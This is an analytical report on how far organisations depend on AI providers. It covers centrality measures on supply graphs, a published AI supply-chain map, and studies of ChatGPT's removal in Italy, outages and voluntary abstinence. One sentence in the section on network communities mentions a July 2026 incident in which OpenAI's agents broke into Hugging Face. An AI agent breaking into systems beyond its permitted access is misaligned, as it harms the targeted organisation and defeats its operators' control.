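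Open models, which anyone can download and run, limit what a provider can charge. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that they trail the best closed models by only about four months. On Vercel, a platform where developers build and run applications, open models processed more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. So large a shift in four months would hardly be possible if changing models were difficult. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Perhaps developers moved bulk work such as sorting and tagging to cheap models and kept the expensive ones for tasks where mistakes do more harm. If so, the same provider is easy to replace for some tasks and hard to replace for others. Vercel's customers are also better equipped to switch than a housing office is.

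Many people also use more than one assistant. *Generative AI Use on the Rise* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey in Japan in which 30.3% used ChatGPT, 29.0% used Gemini and 15.0% used Microsoft's Copilot. These figures add up to 74.3%, but only 56.3% had ever used generative AI, so if they are shares of everyone surveyed, many respondents must use more than one assistant. Someone who already has two assistants can drop one of them quickly.

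ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports a Zapier poll of 500 executives in the United States, in which 47% said their enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service tomorrow. The executives were guessing about an event that most of their firms have never experienced. The question also left no time to find a substitute, and a firm in trouble at first could have a new supplier within days. Zapier sells automation software, so it gains if firms worry about relying on one AI supplier.

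### Replacing a provider and replacing AI

Emerson's point that good alternatives reduce dependence applies separately to relying on one provider and relying on AI as a whole. On the earlier figures, the housing office would lose only 10 hours a month by changing provider but 100 by giving up AI. If its officials get out of practice, it would lose 130 hours a month by giving up AI but still only 10 by changing provider.

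Making AI providers easier to replace can greatly reduce an office's dependence on any one company while increasing its dependence on AI. Suppose an office signs up with three providers that all work through one gateway. Because it can now drop any of them easily, the manager feels safe enough to stop training officials to read letters in full and to leave two vacancies unfilled. Each step is sensible, but the office would now find it harder to work without AI.

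Arthur's model describes the same process if A stands for doing the work with AI and B for doing it by hand. Each office that adopts AI gives software makers a reason to design for AI and colleges a reason to teach it. But in Arthur's model nobody who has chosen B ever leaves, so B never gets worse. Skilled readers of letters do leave or retire, and if nobody trains their successors, working by hand gets worse even for an office that would like to return to it.

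Having several providers may also protect the office less than it seems, because the providers can share suppliers. ITPro reports that 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through Amazon and Google, whose cloud services also resell other companies' models. An office that buys two competing models through the same cloud company can easily replace either model, but the cloud company may be harder to replace because both models depend on the same account, contract and data centres.

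For most firms, AI as a whole still seems easy to give up. About two-thirds of American employers told the Census Bureau in early October that they had not used it in the previous two weeks, and most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no effect on their firm's productivity. These results are hard to reconcile with Zapier's 47%. The polls covered different firms and Zapier's is more recent, which may explain part of the difference. But a firm can also rebuild its procedures around AI and become unable to work without it, yet produce no more than before. Neither survey could detect this, because Yotzov and colleagues asked what AI had changed and Zapier asked what would happen without it. Detecting it would require asking the same firms both questions.

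## How can the centrality of an AI system be measured?

An office that buys two competing models through one cloud company can't tell from its own contracts how many other offices do the same. To find out, somebody has to draw a map that goes beyond each customer's immediate supplier. This map, which network researchers call a graph, consists of points, such as organisations and AI models, and the links between them. On a supply map, each link is an arrow from a supplier to whoever uses its product. Points nearer the suppliers are called upstream, and those nearer the final users downstream.

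Centrality is then a number calculated from the graph, but there are many formulas for it. *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* recounts how, in 1979, Linton Freeman reduced the published formulas to three basic ideas: how many links a point has (degree), how short its paths to other points are (closeness), and how often it lies on the paths between others (betweenness). A point can come first by one formula and last by another, as a small invented market shows.

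### Ten customers, four vendors and two models

Suppose ten organisations each buy an AI assistant from one of four vendors. Vendor A has four customers, B has three, C has two and D has one. A, B and C build their assistants on model M, while D uses model N.

The simplest measure is the number of direct users. If a(v,u) is 1 when an arrow runs from v to u and 0 when none does, then

direct users of v = sum of a(v,u) over all points u

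Model M has three direct users, the vendors A, B and C. Vendor A has four direct users, so by this measure it is more central than M.

Downstream reach follows the arrows further:

reach of v = number of organisations t with a path v → … → t

M reaches nine of the ten organisations through its three vendors, while A still reaches only its own four. The nine may not know that they share a model, since each signed a contract with a vendor.

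The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated a whole market is. It adds up the squares of the market shares:

H = s1² + s2² + … + sn²

The index is 1 if one seller has the whole market, and 1/n if n sellers have equal shares. It is also the chance that two customers, picked at random with replacement, have the same seller. Competition regulators use it, usually with shares of sales, when they review mergers. In the invented market,

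among vendors: 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

among models: 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of vendors or models with equal shares that would produce the same figure. The ten organisations have the equivalent of 3.3 vendors but only 1.2 models. Someone who asked only about vendors would find a fairly competitive market and miss that nine of the ten rely on the same model.

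These results change if the analyst weights customers by size or groups vendors by owner. If D's only customer is a hospital group that spends as much on AI as the other nine organisations together, each model has half the spending, and concentration among models falls from 0.82 to 0.5. If one parent company owns both A and B, concentration among vendors rises from 0.30 to 0.54.

### What happens if a vendor can switch

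If M disappears and nobody has a substitute, nine of the ten organisations lose their assistant. If B can switch to N, only the six customers of A and C do. The measures so far hardly reflect this difference. M still reaches nine organisations as long as B uses it, and concentration among models stays at 0.82. Concentration falls to 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 only if B switches.

A map of current suppliers can't show how many organisations would lose service without M. The analyst also has to ask each vendor what it could use instead, how soon, and at what cost.

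### Betweenness

Intermediaries have a kind of power that the number of direct users doesn't measure. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Betweenness Centrality* gives the example of an academic whose request to the university's chancellor has to go through several people, any of whom could delay or stop it.

Brandes (2001), in *A Faster Algorithm for Betweenness Centrality*, credits the formula for this idea to Freeman (1977) and Anthonisse (1971):

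betweenness of v = sum of σst(v) / σst over all pairs s, t other than v

Here σst is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σst(v) is the number of those that pass through v. If every shortest path from s to t passes through v, the pair adds 1 to v's score. If half of them do, it adds 0.5.

In the invented market, M scores 0. The map shows nothing upstream of M, so every path that includes M starts there, and the formula doesn't count a path's endpoints. Vendor A scores 4 because it lies between M and each of its four customers. The measure therefore ranks a vendor with four customers above the model that serves nine organisations.

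If the map also includes a cloud supplier upstream of M alone, M's score rises from 0 to 12, because M then lies between that supplier and the three vendors and nine organisations downstream. M itself is the same, but the map now starts one step further upstream.

Brandes' algorithm gives the same answer by working backwards from the ends of the paths:

dependency of s on v = sum of (σsv / σsw) × (1 + dependency of s on w)

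The sum runs over the points w that come directly after v on shortest paths from s. Let s be the cloud supplier. The organisations have nothing after them, so each scores 0. A has four organisations directly after it, so it scores 4 × (1 + 0) = 4. Similarly, B scores 3 and C scores 2. M comes directly before these vendors, so it scores (1 + 4) + (1 + 3) + (1 + 2) = 12. The algorithm repeats this for every starting point and adds up the results. Before Brandes published it, the standard method was too slow for networks of more than a few hundred actors. He analysed a network of 4,259 drug users in under eight minutes. Previously, no one had managed to analyse a part of that network with more than 494 users.

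| | Direct users | Organisations downstream | Betweenness if the map starts at the models | Betweenness if it starts at the cloud supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud supplier | 1 | 9 | not on the map | 0 |
| Model M | 3 | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| Model N | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vendor A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Vendor B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Vendor C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Vendor D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cloud supplier now scores 0, although nine organisations ultimately depend on it. If the analyst adds a chipmaker upstream of the cloud supplier, the cloud supplier's score rises to 13, M's rises to 24 and the chipmaker scores 0. Whatever is furthest upstream always scores 0, so the scores depend partly on where the analyst sets the network's boundary.

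Ignoring the direction of the arrows avoids the zero, and on the original map M then scores 47 and A scores 38. The problem is that most of M's 47 comes from pairs that supply each other with nothing, such as a customer of A and a customer of B.

Analysts often divide betweenness by the number of possible pairs so that they can compare networks of different sizes. The map with the cloud supplier has 17 points, so any one point could lie between 16 × 15 = 240 ordered pairs of others, and M's score becomes 12/240 = 0.05. This seems low for a model behind nine of the ten assistants, partly because supply runs only one way. In such a network, a point can score at most 64 of the 240, when eight points are upstream of it and eight downstream. Brandes warned that this scaling becomes a problem for some measures when links have a direction.

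Betweenness can reflect a second route only if the map includes it. If B can use either model, M still scores 12, because the cloud supplier reaches B only through M. If the cloud supplier also serves N, it has two equally short paths to B and to each of B's customers. M then gets half a point instead of one for each of those four pairs, so its score falls to 10.

The choice of measure should depend on what might travel along the links. *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* cites Borgatti's argument that the basic questions are how often traffic passes through a point and how long it takes to get there. A flaw in M spreads from M to nine organisations, so downstream reach is the better measure of its effect. A price rise by the cloud supplier has to go through M's provider, which may absorb it or pass it on. Betweenness counts the routes on which M's provider has this choice.

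### A map drawn from public documents

Real maps have far more points, and their links are much less certain. The map in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) covers November 2022 to October 2026. Most earlier maps covered a single platform, family of models or moment. In 2023, for example, Bommasani and colleagues drew "ecosystem graphs" that connected models, datasets, tasks and organisations. In 2025, Laufer and colleagues analysed two million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

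Cen and colleagues started with 36 providers of large AI models. For each one, software searched Google month by month for pages that mentioned the provider along with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing". A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each page twice, picked out pairs of organisations and classified the link between them as, for example, an investment, a supply relationship, a partnership or a lawsuit. This produced a network of about 9,700 organisations from over 13,000 documents. Most of the analysis used only the 4,520 organisations that appeared at least three times.

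The table lists the six companies with the most links. The first two columns cover established links such as supply, investment, ownership and partnership, and the last two cover only supply links.

| Company | Links, in and out | Betweenness | Supply links, in and out | Actors within two supply steps downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 0.163 | 426 | 1,019 |
| NVIDIA | 1,163 | 0.120 | 275 | 1,017 |
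| Microsoft | 1,031 | 0.115 | 331 | 952 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 0.086 | 311 | 852 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 0.071 | 236 | 924 |
| Amazon | 522 | 0.040 | 198 | 1,018 |

Amazon has less than half as many supply links as Google but reaches almost as many actors in two steps, much as M has fewer direct users than A but reaches more organisations. Unlike M, NVIDIA does not score zero, because the map includes companies upstream of it, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC, and counts partnerships as links in both directions.

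OpenAI ranks first on another measure, PageRank, which gives a point a high score if other high-scoring points link to it. Most arrows on this map run from a supplier or investor to the recipient. If Cen and colleagues ran PageRank in that direction, OpenAI's first place mainly reflects how many large companies supply and fund it, so a high score may indicate that a company depends on others.

The figures for all types of link also have a flaw. In the instructions to the language model, a supply link runs from the supplier to the user, but a "one-sided dependency", where one company simply builds on another's product, runs from the user to the supplier. The first two columns of the table combine both kinds, so some of the paths behind the betweenness scores go downstream and then back upstream. The supply columns don't have this problem.

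To find out who is furthest upstream, Cen and colleagues used SpringRank, which orders the actors so that arrows run from higher to lower positions as far as possible. TSMC ranks highest for supply links, followed by suppliers of chips and computing power such as Groq and Crusoe. Government and corporate buyers are at the bottom. An analyst who counted only links would overlook TSMC, because it is not among the 15 actors with the most links, even though NVIDIA and many others need its chips.

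A simpler reason to distrust the top of the rankings is that all 15 of the most connected actors, both for the main types of link and for supply alone, are companies that the 36 searches named. Snowflake, a data company, was named and ranks eighth with 481 links. TSMC and the chipmaker AMD were not named, so they appear only in documents found by searches for other companies. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of companies skews the rankings towards large model providers. The rankings are therefore better evidence of how the 36 companies rank against each other than of who matters most in the industry.

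### Shares of links and shares of sales

Cen and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl index from links between companies. It is 0.020 for the whole network, 0.036 for links that concern models and 0.054 for chips and other computing hardware. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.82 in the invented market, because they are based on shares of reported links, whereas a regulator would normally use shares of sales. Each link is counted once a month for each pair of companies and type of link, so a $14 billion chip order counts the same as a small pilot project.

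A similar method can be applied to the ten organisations. Without the cloud supplier, their map has 14 links and therefore 28 ends. M is at three of them and A is at five, the largest share. Concentration, the sum of squared shares, is 74/784, or about 0.09, down from 0.82, although no customer has moved. The index can't come near 1 when each link counts for the companies at both ends, because even a company involved in every link has only half of the total.

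An index of this kind is more useful for comparing parts of the same network. Links in hardware are as concentrated as if 18 of its 740 companies shared them equally, and for models the equivalent is about 28 out of 1,204. Cen and colleagues started with 36 providers, and because the figure for models is lower than that, they take it as a sign of both concentration and good coverage. But a search for 36 names will find most of its links around those names, so a figure near 36 would be unsurprising even if the real market were much more dispersed.

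They also conclude that concentration is rising over time, but the evidence is mixed. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all companies have equally many links and approaches 1 if one company has them all, fell in 2023 but rose overall. So did the share of links that the top 10% of companies hold. But their third measure, 1 divided by the Herfindahl index, also rose, which indicates less concentration.

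All three can rise together if a network gains both large and small companies. Suppose a network starts with ten companies that have ten links each. Later it has 20 companies with ten links each and 200 companies with one. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.41, so links are less equally distributed. But the equivalent number of equal companies rises from 10 to about 73, so no single company is as prominent as before. The second change matters more when judging whether one provider dominates. Some of the rise in inequality may also reflect news coverage, if reporters have begun to write about more small AI companies.

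### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is an actor that many others have no good way around. To find candidates, Cen and colleagues used an algorithm that sorts the network into communities, groups whose members have more links with one another than with the rest. One includes OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and another includes Anthropic, Amazon, Salesforce and American federal agencies. Cen and colleagues then counted each actor's neighbours in other communities.

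Google comes first overall with 574 such neighbours. For models, OpenAI leads with 213, ahead of Google (177) and Anthropic (168). For hardware, NVIDIA leads with 165, followed by AMD with 48. Some of that gap is probably because the search looked for NVIDIA by name.

Cen and colleagues infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of these companies. This is plausible but untested, since they didn't remove any company from the graph or record who could replace it. Also, 55% of links run between communities, so many actors may have several routes from one community to another. Similarly, M's number of neighbours in the ten-organisation market would not have shown whether B could switch to N.

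Cen and colleagues left out regulation, lawsuits and security incidents when they ranked the most central actors, but included them when they looked for communities, so the communities need careful interpretation. The United States is in the same community as DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, probably because American restrictions on Chinese companies count as links. Similarly, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face links the two companies.

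### Errors and missing links

To check the language model's work, Cen and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen links with the original pages. They confirmed 45, couldn't check four, and found one error, an investment the model had labelled as proposed although it had already happened. This is a good result, but with only 46 links checked, the true error rate could still be about one in ten. The check covered the title, the two names, and the type and status of each link, but not its direction, on which every claim about upstream and downstream depends.

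This kind of check also can't find missing links, and there must be many. The search was in English and from San Francisco. Paywalled pages were often inaccessible, and Yahoo Finance and TechCrunch together supplied more than a third of the links. Private contracts appear only if somebody writes about them. Anthropic has 236 supply links on the map, including links to its own suppliers, but told investors that it has about 40 million customers. A housing office that buys an assistant from a local software firm would almost certainly not be on the map, and neither would the firm.

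Publicity therefore affects measured centrality. A vendor that announces 50 partnerships with well-known companies has a higher measured degree than one that sells to 5,000 clinics without announcing it. Counting each link only once a month limits the effect of repeated coverage, but it can't add links that no document mentions. About 80% of the links that Cen and colleagues counted in this way come from a single document.

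Measured centrality depends partly on what counts as one organisation. In one study, software extracted over 15,000 names, which the researchers reduced to about 9,700 by merging variants, and they grouped DeepMind, Alphabet and Gemini under Google. That grouping might suit someone interested in who controls the money. But a customer who wants to know whether a failure at Google Cloud would also stop DeepMind's research might need to keep the two separate, and Google would then have fewer links.

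### Why a graph is not an actor-network

The word "network" in actor-network theory misleads people who are used to network maps. Latour complained in 1999 that the World Wide Web had reversed the word's meaning. He and his colleagues had used it to mean a series of transformations, in which whatever is passed along changes at each step. After the Web, people took it to mean "transport without deformation", as if information arrived instantly and intact.

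A graph is closer to the newer meaning of "network", because the arrow from M to vendor A looks the same whatever happens along it. An actor-network theorist would follow a tenant's letter through the housing office as it becomes a paragraph, a priority and a date for the repair crew. A supply map shows all these steps as one arrow from the vendor to the office, and the arrow would be identical for a second office that used the assistant only to correct spelling.

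In *Reassembling the social*, Latour (2005) imagines a student telling a professor that he wants to use actor-network theory because the people he studies at a company form many networks. The professor replies that any social theory can show that, so the student doesn't need this one. By the same reasoning, Cen and colleagues' finding that Google has over a thousand links neither uses actor-network theory nor supports it.

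The two approaches also treat the points in the network differently. Cen and colleagues needed a fixed list of organisations to calculate anything, so they first had to decide whether DeepMind is part of Google. An actor-network theorist would study how DeepMind and Google Cloud come to act as one company in some deals and as separate ones in others, and who gets to speak for both. Law's networks also include machines and texts, while a map of organisations contains only organisations. It leaves out the contract, the consultant's instruction to the model and the official who checks the summaries, any of which might explain why an office can't easily leave its vendor.

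Even when a link between two organisations is well documented, a line on the map doesn't show how long the arrangement has left, who would lose more if it ended, or what either side has had to change to keep it. In April 2026, 35 documents mentioned the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. One described a multi-year partnership and an investment of more than $13 billion, another said that it was no longer exclusive, and a third said that it was breaking down. All of them support the same link on the map. The agreement between OpenAI and the discussion site Reddit began in May 2024 as a strategic partnership that would benefit both sides. By September 2026, the press was describing it as a data licence worth an estimated $70 million that would soon expire.

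Cen and colleagues kept a one-sentence description and a source link for each relationship, which makes their dataset more informative than the graph they calculated from it. The dataset can also help someone planning an actor-network study by showing which suppliers several organisations share and where to start asking questions. The housing office could trace its assistant from the local vendor to a model and then to a cloud company, and find out which other offices share that route. It would still have to read the contract to learn whether the vendor may change the model without asking, and sit with the officials to see which parts of a letter they still read.

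## What happens when the AI system is taken away?

The most direct way to test how much an organisation depends on an AI system is to remove the system, let people use whatever else they have, and measure what gets worse. A government, an employer or a provider can remove a system deliberately, and an outage can make it unavailable by accident.

The effect of removing an AI system depends on how long it is gone. If the housing office's assistant fails for four hours, officials can make phone calls and read the letters the next morning. The office loses almost nothing, even though it would need 100 extra hours a month without the assistant. After a year without it, the office may have hired a skilled reader or shortened the complaint form, and the loss may look small again. Such changes are part of finding a substitute, but researchers who look only at the end of a long removal miss the time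 and money spent adapting.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. It restored access four weeks later, after answering the authority's concerns. The product was then only four months old. Developers in Italy had suddenly lost a tool that developers in neighbouring countries kept, and GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, records what they all do on public projects. Two research teams used these records to estimate the ban's effect by the same basic method:

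effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 1,800 GitHub users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France. It reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT. The paper measured output by releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can download. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, about 2.4% published a release on a given day, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. The standard error was 0.5 points, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about a tenth to nine-tenths. Total activity did not change significantly, and neither did releases by users without an affiliation. The effect on releases disappeared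 over the next three business days.

People in Italy also found ways round the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a computer appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to an anonymising network, was about 9% higher that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that developers had probably lost time getting round the ban. If so, the 50% mostly reflects time lost regaining access to ChatGPT, not the effect of working without it.

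Their next paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced this one. They compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain on the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Less experienced users in Italy became about 10% more likely to produce any output on the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users' output did not change overall, but they closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). The researchers suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices code with faults they couldn't recognise, but accept that it may simply have distracted them.

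Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks afterwards, and matched Italian users with similar users elsewhere for comparison. Productivity, measured as the number of new projects, code updates and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the ban. Novices' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned.

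| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period after the ban began | Two business days, then three more | Four working days | Four weeks, then four more with access restored |
| Main measure | Whether a user published a release that day | Whether a user produced any output that day | Number of contributions per week |
| Who counts as less experienced | Account created after 2016, or few followers | Account created in 2017 or later, about half the sample | Newest quarter of accounts |
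| Less experienced users | Mixed, depending on the definition | About 10% more likely to produce output | 15.2% less output |
| Experienced users | Mixed, depending on the definition | Fewer closed issues, otherwise little change | No significant change |

### Why the Italian studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues explain the conflict by saying that four days are too few for work that goes through cycles of design, testing and feedback. Their own weekly estimates don't support this well. Output fell by about 8% in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied, and by about 3%, 1% and 7% in the next three weeks. Only the first week's estimate is statistically significant. These figures cover all developers together, so the pattern for novices may be different.

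Differences in how the papers measure productivity could explain more of the gap between their results. For example, a novice who normally makes 20 code updates over two days might make 12 over three days during the ban. She would count as more productive in the 2024 paper, because she was active on more days, but less productive in the 2025 one. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they counted actions instead of active days.

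The definitions of a novice also differ. An account opened in 2017 was six years old when the ban began, and its owner may have been programming for longer. The 2024 result could therefore come from people with several years' practice, who could manage without ChatGPT and were better off without its mistakes. But Bonabi and colleagues found no gain among moderately experienced users either, whose output fell by a statistically insignificant 5%.

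The teams also disagree about whether rival chatbots were available in Italy during the ban. The 2024 paper describes Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard as accessible, whereas Bonabi and colleagues cite European launch dates of May 2024 for Claude and July 2023 for Bard. If Bonabi and colleagues are right, most developers could not switch to a rival chatbot, so the ban tested their dependence on chatbots in general and not only on ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot remained available, but output fell by similar amounts in programming languages with and without Copilot support.

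The 2025 estimate seems more reliable, since it covers the whole ban and measures how much people did. But neither team could see who had been using ChatGPT, so every estimate averages users with non-users. If only half the novices had used it and the others were unaffected, a 15.2% fall overall would mean that users' output fell by about 30%. Some users also bypassed the ban, which would make the measured effect too small. The ban shows how much developers needed a chatbot in 2023, before coding agents, so the percentages don't apply to developers today.

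Investors reacted more strongly than developers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that during Italy's four-week chatbot ban, shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI lost about 9% relative to less exposed firms. The ban itself could hardly have cost a firm that much. Perhaps investors feared a longer ban or stricter rules, in which case the fall reflects how much they expected firms to depend on the technology.

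### What outages show

AI services fail often enough for researchers to study many short periods without them. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a preprint, presents a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 technology providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Wu counted 709 disruptions at 17 companies that train their own models, including only those that affected developers and lasted between an hour and a day. At least one of these companies had such a disruption about 14% of the time. Only 5% of status reports gave a cause. Of the developer disruptions with a known cause, 27% came from a cloud supplier, which several AI providers may share.

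Wu then looked at people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. These programs try to profit from opportunities such as small price differences between exchanges. The blockchain records when somebody releases a new program and when existing programs trade, so Wu could separate the work of building software from the work the software does.

When Anthropic or OpenAI had an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 0.67 of its usual level that day. It was 0.82 the next day, 0.66 on the day after and 1.23 on the day after that. The last figure suggests that people were catching up, although it is not statistically distinguishable from normal. Over the four days they still released about 15% less than usual:

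(0.67 + 0.82 + 0.66 + 1.23) / 4 ≈ 0.85

Anyone who had measured only the first day would have put the loss at a third.

During outages, existing programs kept making trades of this kind at 0.99 times the usual rate. They can't consult a cloud model before each trade, because they have to act within milliseconds and a reply takes seconds. Another kind of trade, the forced sale of a borrower's collateral, did fall during outages, but the timing of the drop didn't match the outages well, and Wu doesn't explain it. Wu also can't see which traders use AI, but the same accounts released other kinds of program at about the normal rate, which makes a general slowdown on those days less likely.

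Outages also show that investors use ChatGPT. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% while ChatGPT was down. According to Singapore Management University, Professor Lin and his team found a fall of about 10% during outages. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that private investors' trades matched ChatGPT's reading of the news less closely during outages. Trading less isn't necessarily a loss, though, because an investor who waits an hour may make the same trade later or avoid a bad one. These studies show that ChatGPT affects trading, but not that investors would be worse off without it.

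People can also show little dependence on an AI system during an outage even though it has changed how they work. Wu cites a 2025 study in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant for several months. The agents kept their faster pace when the assistant went down, probably because they had learned its methods.

### Four working days without a chatbot

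Trading records show how much less people did, but not what they did instead. To study that, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked people in South Korea to stop using language models for four consecutive working days. They cite the November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, a company that many websites depend on to deliver their pages, which disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. They rely on press coverage as evidence of how the outage affected work. The effect of losing ChatGPT would be hard to measure in that case, because other tools failed at the same time.

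The researchers recruited eleven frequent users whose questionnaire scores indicated dependence, and excluded one who didn't follow the rules. The remaining ten were aged 22 to 36. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. Whenever participants felt the urge to use a model, they recorded the prompt they would have typed, the difficulty of the task, how they felt and how they would manage instead. All ten gave interviews afterwards.

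The most obvious slowdown was in looking things up. Participants had to work out search terms, retry searches and combine the results themselves. The DJ gave up on researching some equipment because it took too long. The English teacher was surprised by how long it took to find materials, and had to rearrange her schedule or work late. Some work, such as organising information, never got done, and one student put tasks off until the study ended. Others accepted lower quality. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor, decided they didn't need to be perfect.

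Participants were reluctant to ask other people for help in place of the AI system. One feared looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions he could easily look up. Two participants who did ask people found them more helpful than a model.

Participants also valued some of the work they took back. They understood it better because they had followed the reasoning themselves, and they felt more ownership of the result. With less time, they had to decide which tasks mattered most, and some realised they had been handing over work central to their profession. Others decided they didn't need certain skills. A computer science student said she was a researcher, not a developer, and saw no reason to learn to code without help.

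Oh and colleagues treat these difficulties as signs that people had rebuilt their work around the models, not as personal failings. This fits the idea that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks down. Their evidence can show what kinds of difficulty arise, but not how common or serious they are. The ten participants were volunteers in one country who depended on the models, so they can't represent office workers in general. The study also didn't measure their output or compare them with a similar group who kept their models. Participants wrote 200 diary entries, the total the instructions required, so the count doesn't show how often they wanted help.

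The study may understate dependence among heavy users. One student said that she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. People who expect to lose the most can avoid a voluntary test, choose an easy week for it, or, if they know when it will end, put work off until then.

### Choosing the comparison

The effect measured by withdrawing an AI system depends on the comparison group. The Italian studies compared people who lost access to ChatGPT with people who kept it, which shows the effect of not having it. Comparing people who lost access with people who never had AI shows whether using it left them worse at the task than they would otherwise have been.

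Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, randomly assigned 354 Americans to solve fraction problems alone or with a chatbot that already had the answers. After 12 problems, they removed the chatbot without warning and set three more. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had always worked alone. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly on the first 12 problems, which weak participants with a chatbot could get through by asking it for the answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the chatbot.

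They repeated the experiment with 667 people and tested everyone's skill before anyone received help. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%), but it was still statistically significant. People who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers did worst. Those who had access but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the group who never had access, although neither group had received help. Those who chose not to use the chatbot probably differed in some other way, such as motivation, so a fair comparison needs random assignment.

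Using AI doesn't always make people worse at working without it afterwards. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants first did a work task with or without AI, then all answered questions about it unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and less educated participants did slightly better. Both experiments tested people shortly after a single session, so neither shows what years of use would do.

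### How to run a planned withdrawal

The housing office could test the effect of removing the assistant by drawing lots to decide which ten of its twenty officials work without it. Drawing lots prevents anyone from opting out in a busy week. The office should also assign the letters at random, with the same number going to each group. Somebody must check every new letter for dangers such as gas leaks, so that the test doesn't harm tenants.

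The office also has to decide whether to block one provider, which would test its dependence on that provider, or all of them, which would test its dependence on AI. Either way, it should ask officials whether they used a chatbot on their own phones, as Italians used VPNs, because unreported use would make the office look less dependent than it is.

A four-day test without the assistant would be too short if the office normally has ten working days to answer a letter, because officials could leave the difficult letters until the assistant came back. In a four-week test, they would have to deal with most of these during the test. The office should keep recording for a few weeks afterwards to catch any backlog and any lasting change in how officials read.

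The main record is the time spent on letters, including an estimate of the time needed for letters that officials put off:

extra hours = hours worked + change in backlog − hours the comparison group worked

Suppose each group spent 40 hours a week on letters before the test, and wet weather then brings in more complaints about damp. The results might look like this:

| Week | Hours worked without the assistant | Change in backlog, in hours | Hours worked by the comparison group | Extra hours |
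|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | +10 | 44 | 16 |
| 2 | 57 | +2 | 44 | 15 |
| 3 | 60 | −3 | 44 | 13 |
| 4 | 60 | −4 | 44 | 12 |

Counting only the hours worked in the first week gives a loss of just 6 hours, which is too low because officials put off 10 hours of reading. By the fourth week they have cleared some of the backlog and are reading faster. For the whole office, the first week's rate comes to about 140 extra hours a month and the fourth week's to about 100. The difference is roughly the extra time officials need because they are out of practice. The lower figure is the better guide to a long period without AI, and the higher one is better for planning for a sudden outage.

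Hours don't show whether the work got worse. An experienced official could check a sample of letters from each group for missed details, without knowing which group had handled them. Officials could also keep a short diary, using questions like those of Oh and colleagues, to record what they wanted to ask the assistant, whom they asked instead and what they left undone. The diaries might show, for example, that half the group took their hardest letters to the same colleague, and that the office could not cope if both she and the assistant were unavailable.

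## Does a central AI system change what people decide?

The housing office would learn from a planned withdrawal how much extra work its officials have without the assistant, but perhaps not whether the assistant changes which tenants the repair crews visit. The table lists four ways to look for this kind of influence.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Draw lots for who uses the system, then compare decisions | How much the system changes decisions in that setting | Whether the effect lasts, or holds in other settings |
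| Let people decide alone, then show them the system's advice | Who changed their mind, and in which direction | What they would have decided if they had seen the advice first |
| Count how often people overrule the system | How often they openly disagree with it | Why they agree the rest of the time |
| Compare language or choices before and after the system arrived | How far a whole profession has changed | Whether something else caused the change |

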